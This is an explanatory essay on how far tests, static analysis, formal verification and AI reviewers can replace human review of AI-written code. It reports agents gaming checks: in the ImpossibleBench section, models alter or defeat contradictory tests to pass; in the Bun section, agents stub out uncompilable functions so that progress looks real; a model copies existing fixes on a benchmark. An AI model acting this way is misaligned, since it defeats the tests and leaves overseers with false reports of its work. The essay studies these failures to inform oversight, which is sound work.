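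A change's description can mislead reviewers in the same way. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that people may accept detailed, authoritative-looking AI descriptions without checking them. This warning is part of an argument about a proposed system, not a measured result. But at the online shop, an agent might well write that its patch "handles vouchers larger than the order total" when it handles the total correctly but not the voucher.

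A larger group, 40% of the 158, mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as its undocumented rules and existing components. The voucher patch fails for this reason. Human newcomers make the same mistake, but a reviewer usually knows who they are and checks their work accordingly. In the survey, 78% said an author's track record influenced their trust in changes written by people. An agent's earlier successes on other tasks are weak evidence that it knew the shop's voucher policy.

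The person who submits an AI-written change may not understand it either. A developer who writes the voucher function herself has to decide when to mark a voucher as spent, and may think of the unspent £20. If the agent writes it, she may never face the question. When a reviewer asks about the leftover money, she may guess or pass on another answer from the agent. One respondent told Rahman and colleagues that with AI-generated code "there's no author intent to appeal to". Half of the practitioners said they ask the person behind an AI-authored change to clarify complex logic, compared with 71% for human-authored changes. Unclear ownership was a main reason to stop reviewing AI-authored changes for 29%, twice the share for human-authored changes.

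Finally, people tend to check a tool less when it is usually right. Suppose five out of 100 AI-written changes are wrong. A reviewer who approves them all unread makes the right decision 95 times. If she instead spends an hour on each change and spots half of the faults, she is right 97 or 98 times. She has spent 100 hours to stop two or three faults, and she may never hear about the ones she missed. From her own experience, careful reading will seem hardly worth the effort, even if one of the faults would have cost the company a great deal.

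There is only weak evidence that this is already happening. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, people who had reviewed more AI-authored changes had a slightly smaller gap between their trust in human and AI work, but the differences between experience groups were not statistically significant. One test manager in Khojah and colleagues' study expected more logical errors from people than from AI, and paid little attention to code labelled as AI-generated unless there was time to spare. Another participant would glance at the code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise rely on the tests. Perry and colleagues found that programmers can also be overconfident about their own AI-assisted work.

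### How much would more time help?

More reading time alone would probably prevent only a minority of these misses. A reviewer can read the voucher function in under a minute, but she won't learn the shop's policy by reading it again. She would learn more from ten minutes with the terms of sale, or with a colleague who sells the vouchers.

The reasons people gave Braz and colleagues for missing the vulnerabilities support this. Among those with no instructions about security, the three most common reasons for missing the logged password were focusing on something else (nine mentions), overlooking the line (six) and lacking the knowledge (four). A slower reading might have helped the six who overlooked it. For MD5, the most common reasons were lack of knowledge (ten), a focus on something else (five) and wrong assumptions about the code (four). More time with the same 160 lines would fix few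 of those problems. People don't always know why they missed something, so these counts are only a rough guide.

In the same experiment, longer reviews were significantly more likely to find the logged password, but not significantly more likely to find MD5. Patient reading may be enough to expose the password, while MD5 looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know it is insecure. But the two estimates are close enough that the difference could be chance. People who found the password may also have taken longer because they stopped to write about it.

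With enough time, people can expose faults like these, though mostly by writing tests rather than reading the code. Wen and colleagues knew which programs were wrong because people without a time limit had written an average of 34 tests for each puzzle. The students in their study spent longer on the trained model's programs and made more mistakes. But they spent only 18 seconds longer and were already close to the ten-minute limit, so the results don't show that extra time is useless.

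The share of faults that a team catches is roughly the share of changes it reads carefully multiplied by the share of faults it spots in them. The overloaded team in the first section could read 40% of its changes. If its reviewers spotted faults at the rates in Braz and colleagues' experiment, 12% without a reminder about security and 54% with one, the team would catch about 5% of all faults without the reminder and 22% with it.

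| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Team reads 40% of changes | 5% of faults caught | 22% caught |
| Team reads every change | 12% caught | 54% caught |

Reading every change would take two and a half times as many hours and still catch fewer faults than the reminder alone. In practice, a reminder would probably help less than this suggests. Reviewers may stop noticing one they see every day, and a reminder about security wouldn't help them find the missing £20. Reviewers can't look for every kind of fault at once, so a team would need to know in advance which kind to look for.

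Companies that have already had a failure face the same choice between giving reviewers more time and using reviewers who know more. After outages, one firm in Chen and Stratton's study began requiring senior engineers to approve every AI-written change, though Woodruff treats the case as a single anecdote. The rule should help if the earlier reviewers lacked knowledge, because senior engineers are more likely to know what a change might break. But if those reviewers were rushed, the rule could make matters worse, because there are few senior engineers and they have the least time to read the changes.

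## How far can tests stand in for reading the code?

The online shop could have found the voucher fault without anyone reading the function. A test that spends a £50 voucher on a £30 order and checks that £20 remains would have failed the first time it ran. If the shop keeps running that test, it will fail again whenever a programmer or coding agent reintroduces the fault.

The ability to test software is the main reason to think that it is easier to oversee than most other work AI could do. A company may not learn that a contract has a bad clause until a dispute arises, but it can run a program to see what it does with a £50 voucher. Repeating a test takes almost no effort, so a server can run thousands of them after every change. If a bad change gets through, the team can usually restore the previous version quickly.

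But restoring the old code doesn't undo what the new code did. The shop would still have to find and repay the customers who lost money. If the SQL injection flaw had exposed everyone's orders, no later version could make them private again. A team also can't roll back a change it doesn't know is faulty. The case for accepting code unread therefore depends mostly on how much the tests catch.

### What a passing test proves

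A passing test proves only that the part of the result it checks matched the answer someone wrote down, for the inputs it used and on the machine that ran it.

The agent's own test used a £10 voucher on a £30 order, so it proved nothing about larger vouchers. Suppose a colleague adds a test with the £50 voucher and checks that the customer has nothing to pay. That test also passes, because it checks only the total and the fault is in what happens to the voucher. The two tests together run every line of the function, so a tool that counts executed lines would report 100%.

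The expected answer written into a test can also be wrong. An agent that wrongly treats a voucher as used up after one purchase may write a test that requires this behavior. The test then passes on the faulty function and fails when somebody corrects it. An agent's own tests are therefore weak evidence that a plausible patch is correct, since the same mistake can produce both the code and the test.

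The hard part of testing more inputs is working out the right answers. Orders of up to £200 and vouchers of up to £100, in whole pence, make 200 million combinations. A computer could run this short function on all of them, but nobody is going to write down the expected result for each one.

### Checking more without writing more answers

In *randomised input testing*, a program generates the inputs and checks each result against a general rule instead of an individual answer. For vouchers, the rule might be that the amount the customer pays plus the amount taken off the voucher equals the order total. In the £30 example, the customer pays nothing and £50 comes off the voucher, which breaks the rule. If the program picks order totals and voucher values at random from the same range, the voucher will be larger than the order total about half the time, so the fault would show up almost immediately.

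But someone has to think of the rule, and anyone who does has already asked the question that the reviewer missed. The method takes less insight to use when the rule is only that the program mustn't crash, which is why it suits code that has to handle any input strangers send it.

*Comparison with an older version* takes the expected results from the program that the change replaces. If the shop runs the old and corrected versions of the free-delivery rule on every order total from nothing to £200, they disagree only at exactly £50. A reviewer can judge that difference without reading any code. The method works best when behaviour shouldn't change at all, as when programmers reorganise code or translate it into another language. It can't help much with the voucher function, which has no older version. It would also miss the forgotten invoice page, where the old and new results are identical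 but should differ.

*Mutation testing* measures the test suite instead of the code. A tool plants small faults in the program, one at a time, and counts how many make a test fail. The table shows four faults planted in the voucher function. The last column shows the results with two tests added. One checks that a £50 voucher leaves nothing to pay on a £30 order, and the other checks that the shop marks a £10 voucher as spent after use.

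| Planted fault | Agent's test only | With two more tests |
|---|---|---|
| Add the voucher's value instead of subtracting it | caught | caught |
| Remove the `max` | missed | caught |
| Replace the zero with a one | missed | caught |
| Don't mark the voucher as spent | missed | caught |

The score rises from 25% to 100%, but the customer still loses her £20. Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect changes to what the code does now. If the code's current behaviour is wrong, a perfect score means that the tests enforce that behaviour. A low score is more informative, because a team whose tests miss three out of four planted faults shouldn't rely on them instead of having someone read the code.

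### From a catch rate to a number of faults

Suppose that 30 of every 100 changes are wrong, and that the tests catch 80% of the wrong ones and pass all the good ones. They stop 24 changes and pass 76, of which six are wrong. In general, if *w* is the share of changes that are wrong and *c* is the share of those that the tests catch,

*share of passing changes that are wrong = w × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − w × c)*

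| | Tests catch 80% | Tests catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that pass, out of 100 | 76 | 85 |
| Wrong changes among them | 6 (7.9%) | 15 (17.6%) |
| Wrong changes that pass, out of 300 | 18 | 45 |

If the volume triples, the tests would have to catch 93% of the wrong changes to let through only six.

That example gives each change one attempt, but agents usually see which tests failed and try again. If each new attempt corrects half of the failed changes, and the tests still catch 80% of those that remain wrong, then 12 of the 24 failures are corrected and pass, two or three are still wrong but pass anyway, and the rest are retried. By the time everything has passed, 20 of the 24 are right and four are wrong. All 100 changes now pass, but ten of them are faulty, up from the six that passed on the first attempt. Retrying also fixed 20 changes, so it may well be worthwhile, but a pass after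 several attempts is weaker evidence that a change is correct than a pass on the first.

Teams seldom know what share of bugs their tests catch. A mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults that the tests detect, is a rough estimate. It is probably too high, because planted faults are small slips, while coding agents also misunderstand what people want.

### Would maintainers accept the patches that pass?

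METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with the judgments of people who know the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent gets a problem's description and the code as it stood at the time, and an automatic grader runs tests on the agent's patch.

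METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 problems. The grader had passed 265 of these patches. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had long since merged. They didn't know which patches came from AI.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had already gone into the real software. METR treated this as the level of noise in human judgment and divided all acceptance rates by 68%. After this adjustment, the models' maintainer acceptance rate was still, on average, 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. METR summarizes this as maintainers rejecting roughly half of the models' patches that pass the tests. Before the adjustment, its figures imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of those patches.

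Half of the patches were unacceptable, but not all of those were wrong. Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Poor quality makes software harder to maintain, but tests of behaviour aren't designed to detect it. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also had more patches rejected because they didn't work. Claude Opus 4 mostly turned patches that would have failed the tests into patches that worked but were badly written, and GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

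Some of the objections were substantive, however. METR also asked how far each patch had got towards something the maintainer would merge. About 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. By that more lenient measure, the models again scored about half as high as they did on the tests.

The artificial conditions both helped and hurt the agents. Maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for. But each agent had one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR saw weak signs that the gap was widening over time, but these largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available when released. The study is therefore little help in predicting how newer models would do.

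These were also small changes, with the human patches averaging about 17 lines. The same problem appears in Zhao and colleagues' security tasks, where most of the agents' code that passed the functional tests was insecure.

### When the test is wrong

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. It recommended using a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead.

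OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro as well, found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Some of these tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had vague or misleading descriptions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A separate audit, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names the original programmer had chosen.

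OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* says the tests are so strict because people wrote them to check one particular fix, not to define what any correct fix must do. If the shop's programmer had created an error called `VoucherExpired` and her test looked for that name, an agent that called it `ExpiredVoucher` would fail, although a customer would see no difference.

METR found far fewer wrongful rejections than OpenAI did. Its maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and would have accepted a patch for only one. Part of the difference may be due to selection, since OpenAI chose problems that models kept failing, where one would expect more faulty tests. METR's sample was also small, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

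A company's own tests can be too strict in the same way, so a failed test doesn't always mean the code is wrong. In the example with 100 changes, suppose the tests also reject 10% of the 70 good ones. Then 31 changes fail, and seven of them, almost a quarter, are fine. Someone has to read both the code and the test to find out which is wrong. If nobody does, the agent may rewrite good code to satisfy a bad test.

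### Passing the tests without doing the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents do that by altering the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task. For example, a description might call for a function that returns 2 for a certain input, while the test passes only if the function returns 3. The instructions tell agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent that follows these instructions should therefore pass none of the tasks.

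GPT-5 cheated to pass 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench in which one of the tests' expected answers was wrong. When the tasks instead had an added test that contradicted an existing one, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, and OpenAI's o3 49%. The average for all eight models was 38%. Agents cheated much less on short, self-contained puzzles, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one wrong expected answer.

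The rates depend heavily on the working arrangements. These are GPT-5's results on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed by breaking the specification |
|---|---|
| Looser instructions | 66% |
| Strict instructions | 54% |
| Strict instructions and a way to stop and call for a person | 9% |
| Tests hidden from the agent | close to zero |

Giving the agent a way to ask a person to step in also cut o3's cheating rate from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating in the models the researchers tried it on, but it lowered their scores on the ordinary tasks, because the agents could no longer use the tests to find their own mistakes. Letting agents see the tests but not change them restored much of the lost performance but prevented only some kinds of cheating.

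Zhong and colleagues also found that allowing up to ten submissions instead of one raised the average pass rate on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

These rates apply only to tasks where no honest solution can pass the tests, so they don't mean that GPT-5 cheated on half of its ordinary work. If 5% of a company's tasks had such tests, a 54% rate would affect 2.7% of all tasks, and a 9% rate less than 0.5%. Those shares are small, but all of the resulting changes would pass their tests, so a team that read only the failures would miss them. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and the newer Claude models in the study cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

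More recently, The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, researchers at the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions on the benchmark. When Cursor blocked access to the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

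If these second-hand figures are right, the model had looked up the fix for about 55% of all tasks, but its score dropped by only 14 points when it couldn't look fixes up. It could apparently solve most of those tasks anyway, though it may have remembered some fixes from training. A company's own project usually has no finished fix to copy, so copying matters mainly because it inflates the benchmark scores that managers might use to decide how far to trust an agent.

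### A million lines in 11 days

The most impressive case for relying on tests is Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs that people download more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that about 64 copies of the model worked at once at the peak, with one engineer supervising. After 11 days, Sumner merged a change that added just over a million lines. He estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so he has a strong incentive to present the project as a success.

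Nobody could have read all the code in that time. One person reading 500 lines an hour, day and night for 11 days, would get through 13% of it.

Sumner relied instead on tests built up over years for the Zig version. They were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they could test the Rust version unchanged. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million checks. It included tests for memory leaks and for behaviour under extreme load. Sumner merged the change only after the whole suite had passed on six platforms, and he checked that the tests were actually running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test to make the suite pass.

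Tests were one of several safeguards. Two AI reviewers checked each piece of code, and Sumner read a lot of it himself, side by side with the original. He also watched how the agents worked. When he asked them to get the code to compile, they began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, which would have looked like progress if he had checked only whether the code compiled. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

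By July, the team had fixed all 19 known bugs that the translation had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the code that updated a list was inside a check that Rust removes from the version users download, so the update worked only in the developers' own version. In another, the new program crashed on text with an odd number of bytes, while the old one had ignored the last byte.

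A third fault was visible in the code. The agents had set the size of a block of memory to 64 where the original used 2,048, and a comment beside it marked the number as a placeholder until a later phase. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Anyone who read that line would probably have questioned it. The tests passed because none of them needed that many names.

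Anthropic put the new version into Claude Code in June, well before its official release, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the unreleased version number in his own copy. Prisma, which hosts other people's applications, tried it on memory leaks and connection failures encountered with the old version and found that the new version handled them well. The Bun team also began testing the code that interprets files by giving it randomised inputs. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 pull requests with fixes, which people reviewed.

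Bun (2026) announced the first official Rust release, version 1.4, on 20 August. Two weeks later, the notes for the next version listed 15 more regressions, meaning faults in things that had worked before 1.4. Some were serious for the people affected. For example, requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could end too early, and some downloads could lose their last part. In the notes, Bun doesn't attribute these faults to the translation, and version 1.4 also contained many new features, so some may have other causes. Even if the translation caused them all, 34 known faults in a million new lines is a very good result. The Rust version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count.

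The project was unusually well suited to tests. The right behaviour was whatever the old program did, thousands of existing tests checked for it, and the agents that wrote the new code had not written those tests. The engineer in charge had written the original program himself. He also had three months between merging the code and releasing it, when early users could run into problems the tests had missed. By contrast, a coding agent that adds vouchers to an online shop has no old behaviour to match, and someone who knows the shop's rules still has to write the tests.

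## What can static analysis and formal proof settle without a reader?

Static analysis and formal proof work from the code itself, so unlike tests, they can cover inputs nobody thought to try, such as the strange text an attacker might type into the online shop's order search.

### Following a customer's text to the database

The order search with the SQL injection flaw takes four lines:

```python
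email = request.form["email"]
address = email.strip()
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + address + "'"
database.run(query)
```

*Taint tracking*, a common kind of static analysis, uses one list of places where untrusted text enters a program and another of operations where such text could do harm. The web form in the first line is on the first list, so the analyser marks `email` as tainted. The second line only removes spaces from the ends, so `address` is tainted too. The third line joins `address` to the rest of the command, which taints `query`, and the fourth passes `query` to the database, an operation on the second list. The analyser then reports a possible injection, without anyone having run the program or thought of an attack. If the programmer sends the address separately from the command, no tainted text reaches `query` and the analyser reports nothing.

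Now suppose the shop adds a function after the second line that rejects any address containing a quotation mark. This attack no longer works, but an analyser with no rule for the new function will still warn of it. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes false alarms like this one and notes that the designers of most such tools would rather report a harmless pattern than miss a real flaw.

### Why every analyser makes mistakes

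Nobody can build an analyser that is right about every program. If an analyser could always tell whether a program ever sends untrusted text to the database, it could also be used to tell whether any given program ever finishes. You would take a program that doesn't use the database and add a last line that sends untrusted text to the database. The new program would send that text only if the original part finished. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell whether a program finishes for all programs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

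A tool can still be right about most of the programs people write. But it must sometimes miss a fault, raise a false alarm or reject correct code, and its designers can choose only which of these errors it makes.

### How many real flaws analysers find

*Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) tested static analysis tools on 320 real vulnerabilities in Rust programs. Each of the listed tools missed at least 94% of them, and on average about 80% of the tools' warnings were false. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to check a warning, finding one real flaw takes about 50 minutes. Rust may be an especially hard case because its compiler already rejects many familiar faults. *Memoir* (2026) cites several studies that found false-alarm rates above 50% for real projects in general.

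Two experiments used AI-written code. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), people checked each sample for a particular weakness and found it in 39%. The researchers then ran two popular analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, on the same samples. *Broken by Default* (2026) started with 90 flaws that a mathematical solver had proved to be real.

| Code | Tool | Flaws found | Warnings that were right |
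|---|---|---|---|
| Real Rust vulnerabilities | several analysers | 0.3% to 5.9% | about 20% on average |
| AI-written, checked by people | CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| AI-written, checked by people | Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| AI-written, proved by a solver | CodeQL | 0% | – |

In the last experiment, Semgrep and another tool, Bandit, together flagged two of the 90 flaws, and only because the same code also contained something else suspicious. Many of the flaws were integer overflows. Suppose a program reserves four bytes of memory per item and stores the total number of bytes in 32 bits. For 1,073,741,825 items, the total is too large to fit and wraps around to 4, so the program reserves four bytes for over a billion items. Nothing in the line looks unusual, so an analyser has to do the arithmetic to find the fault. The 0% is a good reason to expect such tools to miss overflows, but it would be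 a poor estimate for other flaws, because the test cases were chosen using a solver that is good at arithmetic.

Analysers are best at finding dangerous code, such as a database command assembled from a customer's text. *SPLASH* (2026) explains that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Suppose the shop shows order 1001 to anyone who requests it, without checking that the order is theirs. Every line of code on that page is harmless in itself. A team can write a rule that every page showing an order must call the ownership check, and an analyser can then report any page that doesn't, but someone first has to decide which pages are private. No general rule would include this shop's own policies either, such as letting customers keep the unspent part of a voucher.

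### Ruling out faults with types and memory-safe languages

The shop could also forbid the risky code. Many programming languages give each value a type, such as number or text, and reject a program that uses a value of the wrong type. The shop could create a type called `Command`, which programmers can build only from text fixed in the program, and a database function that accepts only that type. The third line of the order search would then fail to compile, and reviewers could stop looking for this kind of injection. The rule would also block some harmless code, such as a command that takes a column name from a settings file.

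Memory-safe languages apply the same approach to memory errors. In C and C++, a program can reserve space for ten items and write an eleventh, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. Attackers exploit such errors to take control of devices. Ordinary Rust code stops running instead of writing past the end of a list, and the compiler rejects code that could use memory after releasing it.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports about 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust in Google's Android system, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure is based on one vulnerability in five million lines, which Google fixed before release, and people have had far longer to find faults in the older code. But even if the true Rust rate were ten times higher, the C and C++ rate would still be about 500 times the Rust rate. According to The Hacker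 News (2025), memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024.

Rust also seems to make review easier. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Google also rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same developers wrote both, though they may have chosen Rust for different kinds of work. If reading time also fell by 25%, the load of the overloaded team in the first section would drop from 2.5 to about 1.9, which is still far too high.

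About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks labelled `unsafe`, where programmers can do things the compiler can't check. Reviewers at least know where these blocks are. But a memory-safe program can still do the wrong thing. Rust's compiler accepted the translated version of Bun with 64 in place of 2,048, because both numbers are valid sizes.

### Proving that a program meets its specification

*Formal verification* goes further by proving that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what it must do, for every permitted input. Someone writes the specification, a person or an AI system writes the proof, and a separate program checks the proof. With *Verus*, a tool for Rust, programmers add the specification and hints for the proof to the code, and a solver works out the remaining steps, as *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) explains.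 *Dafny*, a language built for verification, also relies on a solver. In *Lean*, the author usually supplies more of the proof, and a small core program checks it.

The checker only has to verify a proof it is given, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. It will reject some correct programs because nobody has found a proof for them. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) points out that its method's guarantee holds whatever the language model does, provided the checking tools are sound.

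The guarantee is only as good as the specification. Suppose a team wants a function that sorts a list of prices, and writes the specification "no item in the output is larger than the item after it". This program satisfies it:

```python
def sort(prices):
    return []
```

If a team's only rule for a price-sorting program is that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list is trivial to prove correct, because an empty list has no items out of order. The team could also require the output to be as long as the input, but a program that returns a list of zeros would still pass. A better second rule is that every price must appear in the output exactly as often as in the input. Any program that meets both rules sorts the prices correctly.

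A program that meets its specification might still be useless. *P³* (2026) notes that agents can write impractically slow programs when nothing limits the running time. For example, a program could sort 20 prices by trying every possible order until it finds the right one. At a billion orders a second, that could take 77 years.

### How well AI models write verified code

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave nine models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Together, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any model succeeded. The best single models did considerably worse, as the table below shows. On DafnyBench, an older benchmark where the program already exists and the model only adds hints for the proof, the best single-model score rose from 68%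 in June 2024 to 89%.

Scores have since risen quickly. On Verina, a set of 189 small tasks in Lean, no model in that study solved more than about 15%. By August 2026, *P³* reported 68% to 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, depending on the method. Some of the improvement probably comes from better tools, because the earlier models had only five attempts and little feedback.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) retested CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, on which earlier systems had completed just one of 161 problems from start to finish. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) cites results on VeruSAGE-Bench, a set of 849 proofs from real Verus projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whole projects in Lean.

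| Benchmark | What the model writes | Best single model | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, Dafny | program and proof | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% |
| Vericoding, Verus | program and proof | GPT-5 | 30.9% |
| Vericoding, Lean | program and proof | GPT-5 | 17.9% |
| Verina, Lean | program and proof | Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.6% |
| CLEVER, 78 sound problems | program and proof | GPT-5.4 | 92.3% |
| VeruSAGE-Bench, Verus | proof only | Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.9% |
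| Vero, 43 Lean projects | program and proof | GPT-5.5 | 63% |

Larger projects remain difficult. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications in Vero but completed only 27 of the 43 projects within the 90-minute limit, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. The unproved specifications tended to depend on the same few facts about the whole project, which the agent had not worked out.

Silva and colleagues found a similar weakness. A proof usually rests on *lemmas*, smaller results that someone must think of and prove first. One short function checks that a list is in order and that no number appears more than twice, yet its proof uses 17 lemmas. Most benchmarks supply the lemmas. Silva and colleagues removed them step by step from real projects, creating a series of increasingly hard tasks for each proof. GPT-6 Sol completed the final task, with every lemma removed, for 52 of the 60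 proofs they sampled. But it could reliably solve only 35% of all the tasks, because it failed mostly on the longest proofs, which have the most tasks.

Proofs are also long. In Vero, GPT-5.5 typically wrote 65 lines of program and 1,077 lines of proof. Nobody has to read the proof, but a change to the program can break it, and the agent must then repair it.

The best-known verified system is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Specialists spent years writing its proofs of correctness and security. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) counts about 70,000 facts to prove for roughly 10,000 lines of C. At an AI agent's average cost per benchmark problem, proving them would take about $0.9 million in model fees, or $90 per line. Including facts from earlier versions of the code would double the total. The estimate assumes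 that an agent would succeed, which nobody has tested. The expense might be justified for a kernel that runs on many devices, but it wouldn't be for the shop's voucher page.

### Could people review specifications instead?

If machines can check the proofs, people could read the specifications instead of the code. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that once developers accept AI-written code with little or no review, specifications become the only scalable way to check that the code does what they intended. The best argument for this approach is that a specification can stay the same when the code changes. If an agent rewrites a sorting function 50 times to make it faster, a person needs to read its specification only once.

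Specifications can be long, though. Sorting needs only two rules, but the projects in Vero have 2,705 specifications for 743 functions, or about 63 per project. GPT-5.5 typically wrote 65 lines of code per project, so there was nearly one specification for each line. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 65 lines don't include the data types and helper functions that Ye and colleagues supplied. Even so, reading the specifications instead of the code might save little time in projects like these.

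People also misread assertions, which are statements about what a function's result should be. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, on AI-written assertions in Python, so nobody had to learn a specification language. Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident about both.

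In the hardest case, the function returned the items that two lists share, without repeats. The incorrect statement required a repeat whenever the first list contained one, and only 10% of participants noticed the error. More experienced programmers did no better. Explanations in plain English didn't help overall, and vague ones made people more confident.

Suppose 10% of a team's specifications are wrong and its reviewers are this accurate. Out of 100 specifications, they would approve 67 correct ones and five wrong ones, and reject 23 correct ones. About 7% of the approved specifications would be wrong, compared with 10% before review. A team that knows its own software should do better than strangers who spent about two minutes on each statement.

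A proof attempt would also expose some of the mistakes these programmers missed. The incorrect statements in Kaufman and Murali's study all rule out at least one right answer, so nobody could prove that a correct program satisfies them. Specifications that are too weak are more dangerous because a wrong program can pass, as the empty list does. Participants were only slightly better than chance at judging how complete a correct statement was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.18 with the number of planted faults the statement could detect.

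Experts make these mistakes too. Sosso and colleagues used AI agents to examine CLEVER's 161 human-written specifications and found 80 that were arguably faulty. The CLEVER team reviewed the findings and accepted them all. In 21 of the 80, the writer had misinterpreted the plain-English description of the task. In 15, the writer had used "and" instead of "if". At the shop, a programmer might mean "if the voucher is worth more than the order, the customer pays nothing", but write "the voucher is worth more than the order, and the customer pays nothing". No program can make that true for a £10 voucher on a £30 order, so an agent would get stuck and someone would probably investigate. But many of the faulty specifications didn't stop the agents. The agent using Claude proved programs correct against 34 of them, and did so more often when the fault made the specification weaker.

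Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification is impossible or contradicts another, which helped correct several errors. No such proof can show that a specification includes everything people want. In five cases, agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one, which still met every specification because none required efficiency. The shop could prove that its checkout charges the right amount for delivery and still forget to specify that the invoice must show the same amount. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) warns that checking AI-written specifications usually requires costly human review, and calls this a central bottleneck.

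Reviewing specifications is most promising where the rules are short and stable, as in encryption, file formats or data storage. Suppose the overloaded team could prove 30 of its 80 weekly changes against specifications that people had already reviewed. Reviewing the other 50 at an hour and a half each would still take 75 hours, and the team has 48. Many of those 50 would presumably change the rules, for example by adding a new kind of voucher, so somebody would have to decide what the specification should be.

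## Can AI reviewers or better triage make up the shortfall?

Even with formal proofs for some of its changes, the overloaded team has more to read than it can finish in its 48 hours a week. It could have AI systems read some of the changes, or read fewer changes and choose them better.

### The case for ending mandatory human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that coding agents can now serve every purpose of review more cheaply than people can. An agent can search the whole project, its tests and its history, while a person mostly looks at the changed lines. It can also fix a fault and rerun the tests without waiting for a colleague to be free. He expects agents to pass on knowledge by writing explanations and updating the documentation at each merge, which he thinks would work better than a busy colleague's remarks.

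He also calls it a dead end to have agents write code and people review it. In his view, AI-written code can look right while containing errors that a person won't see on a screen, so human approval becomes a formality. Meanwhile, the review queue grows as coding gets faster. He proposes that an independent agent review each change, and that a person step in only when the agent is unsure or the change exceeds a set level of risk.

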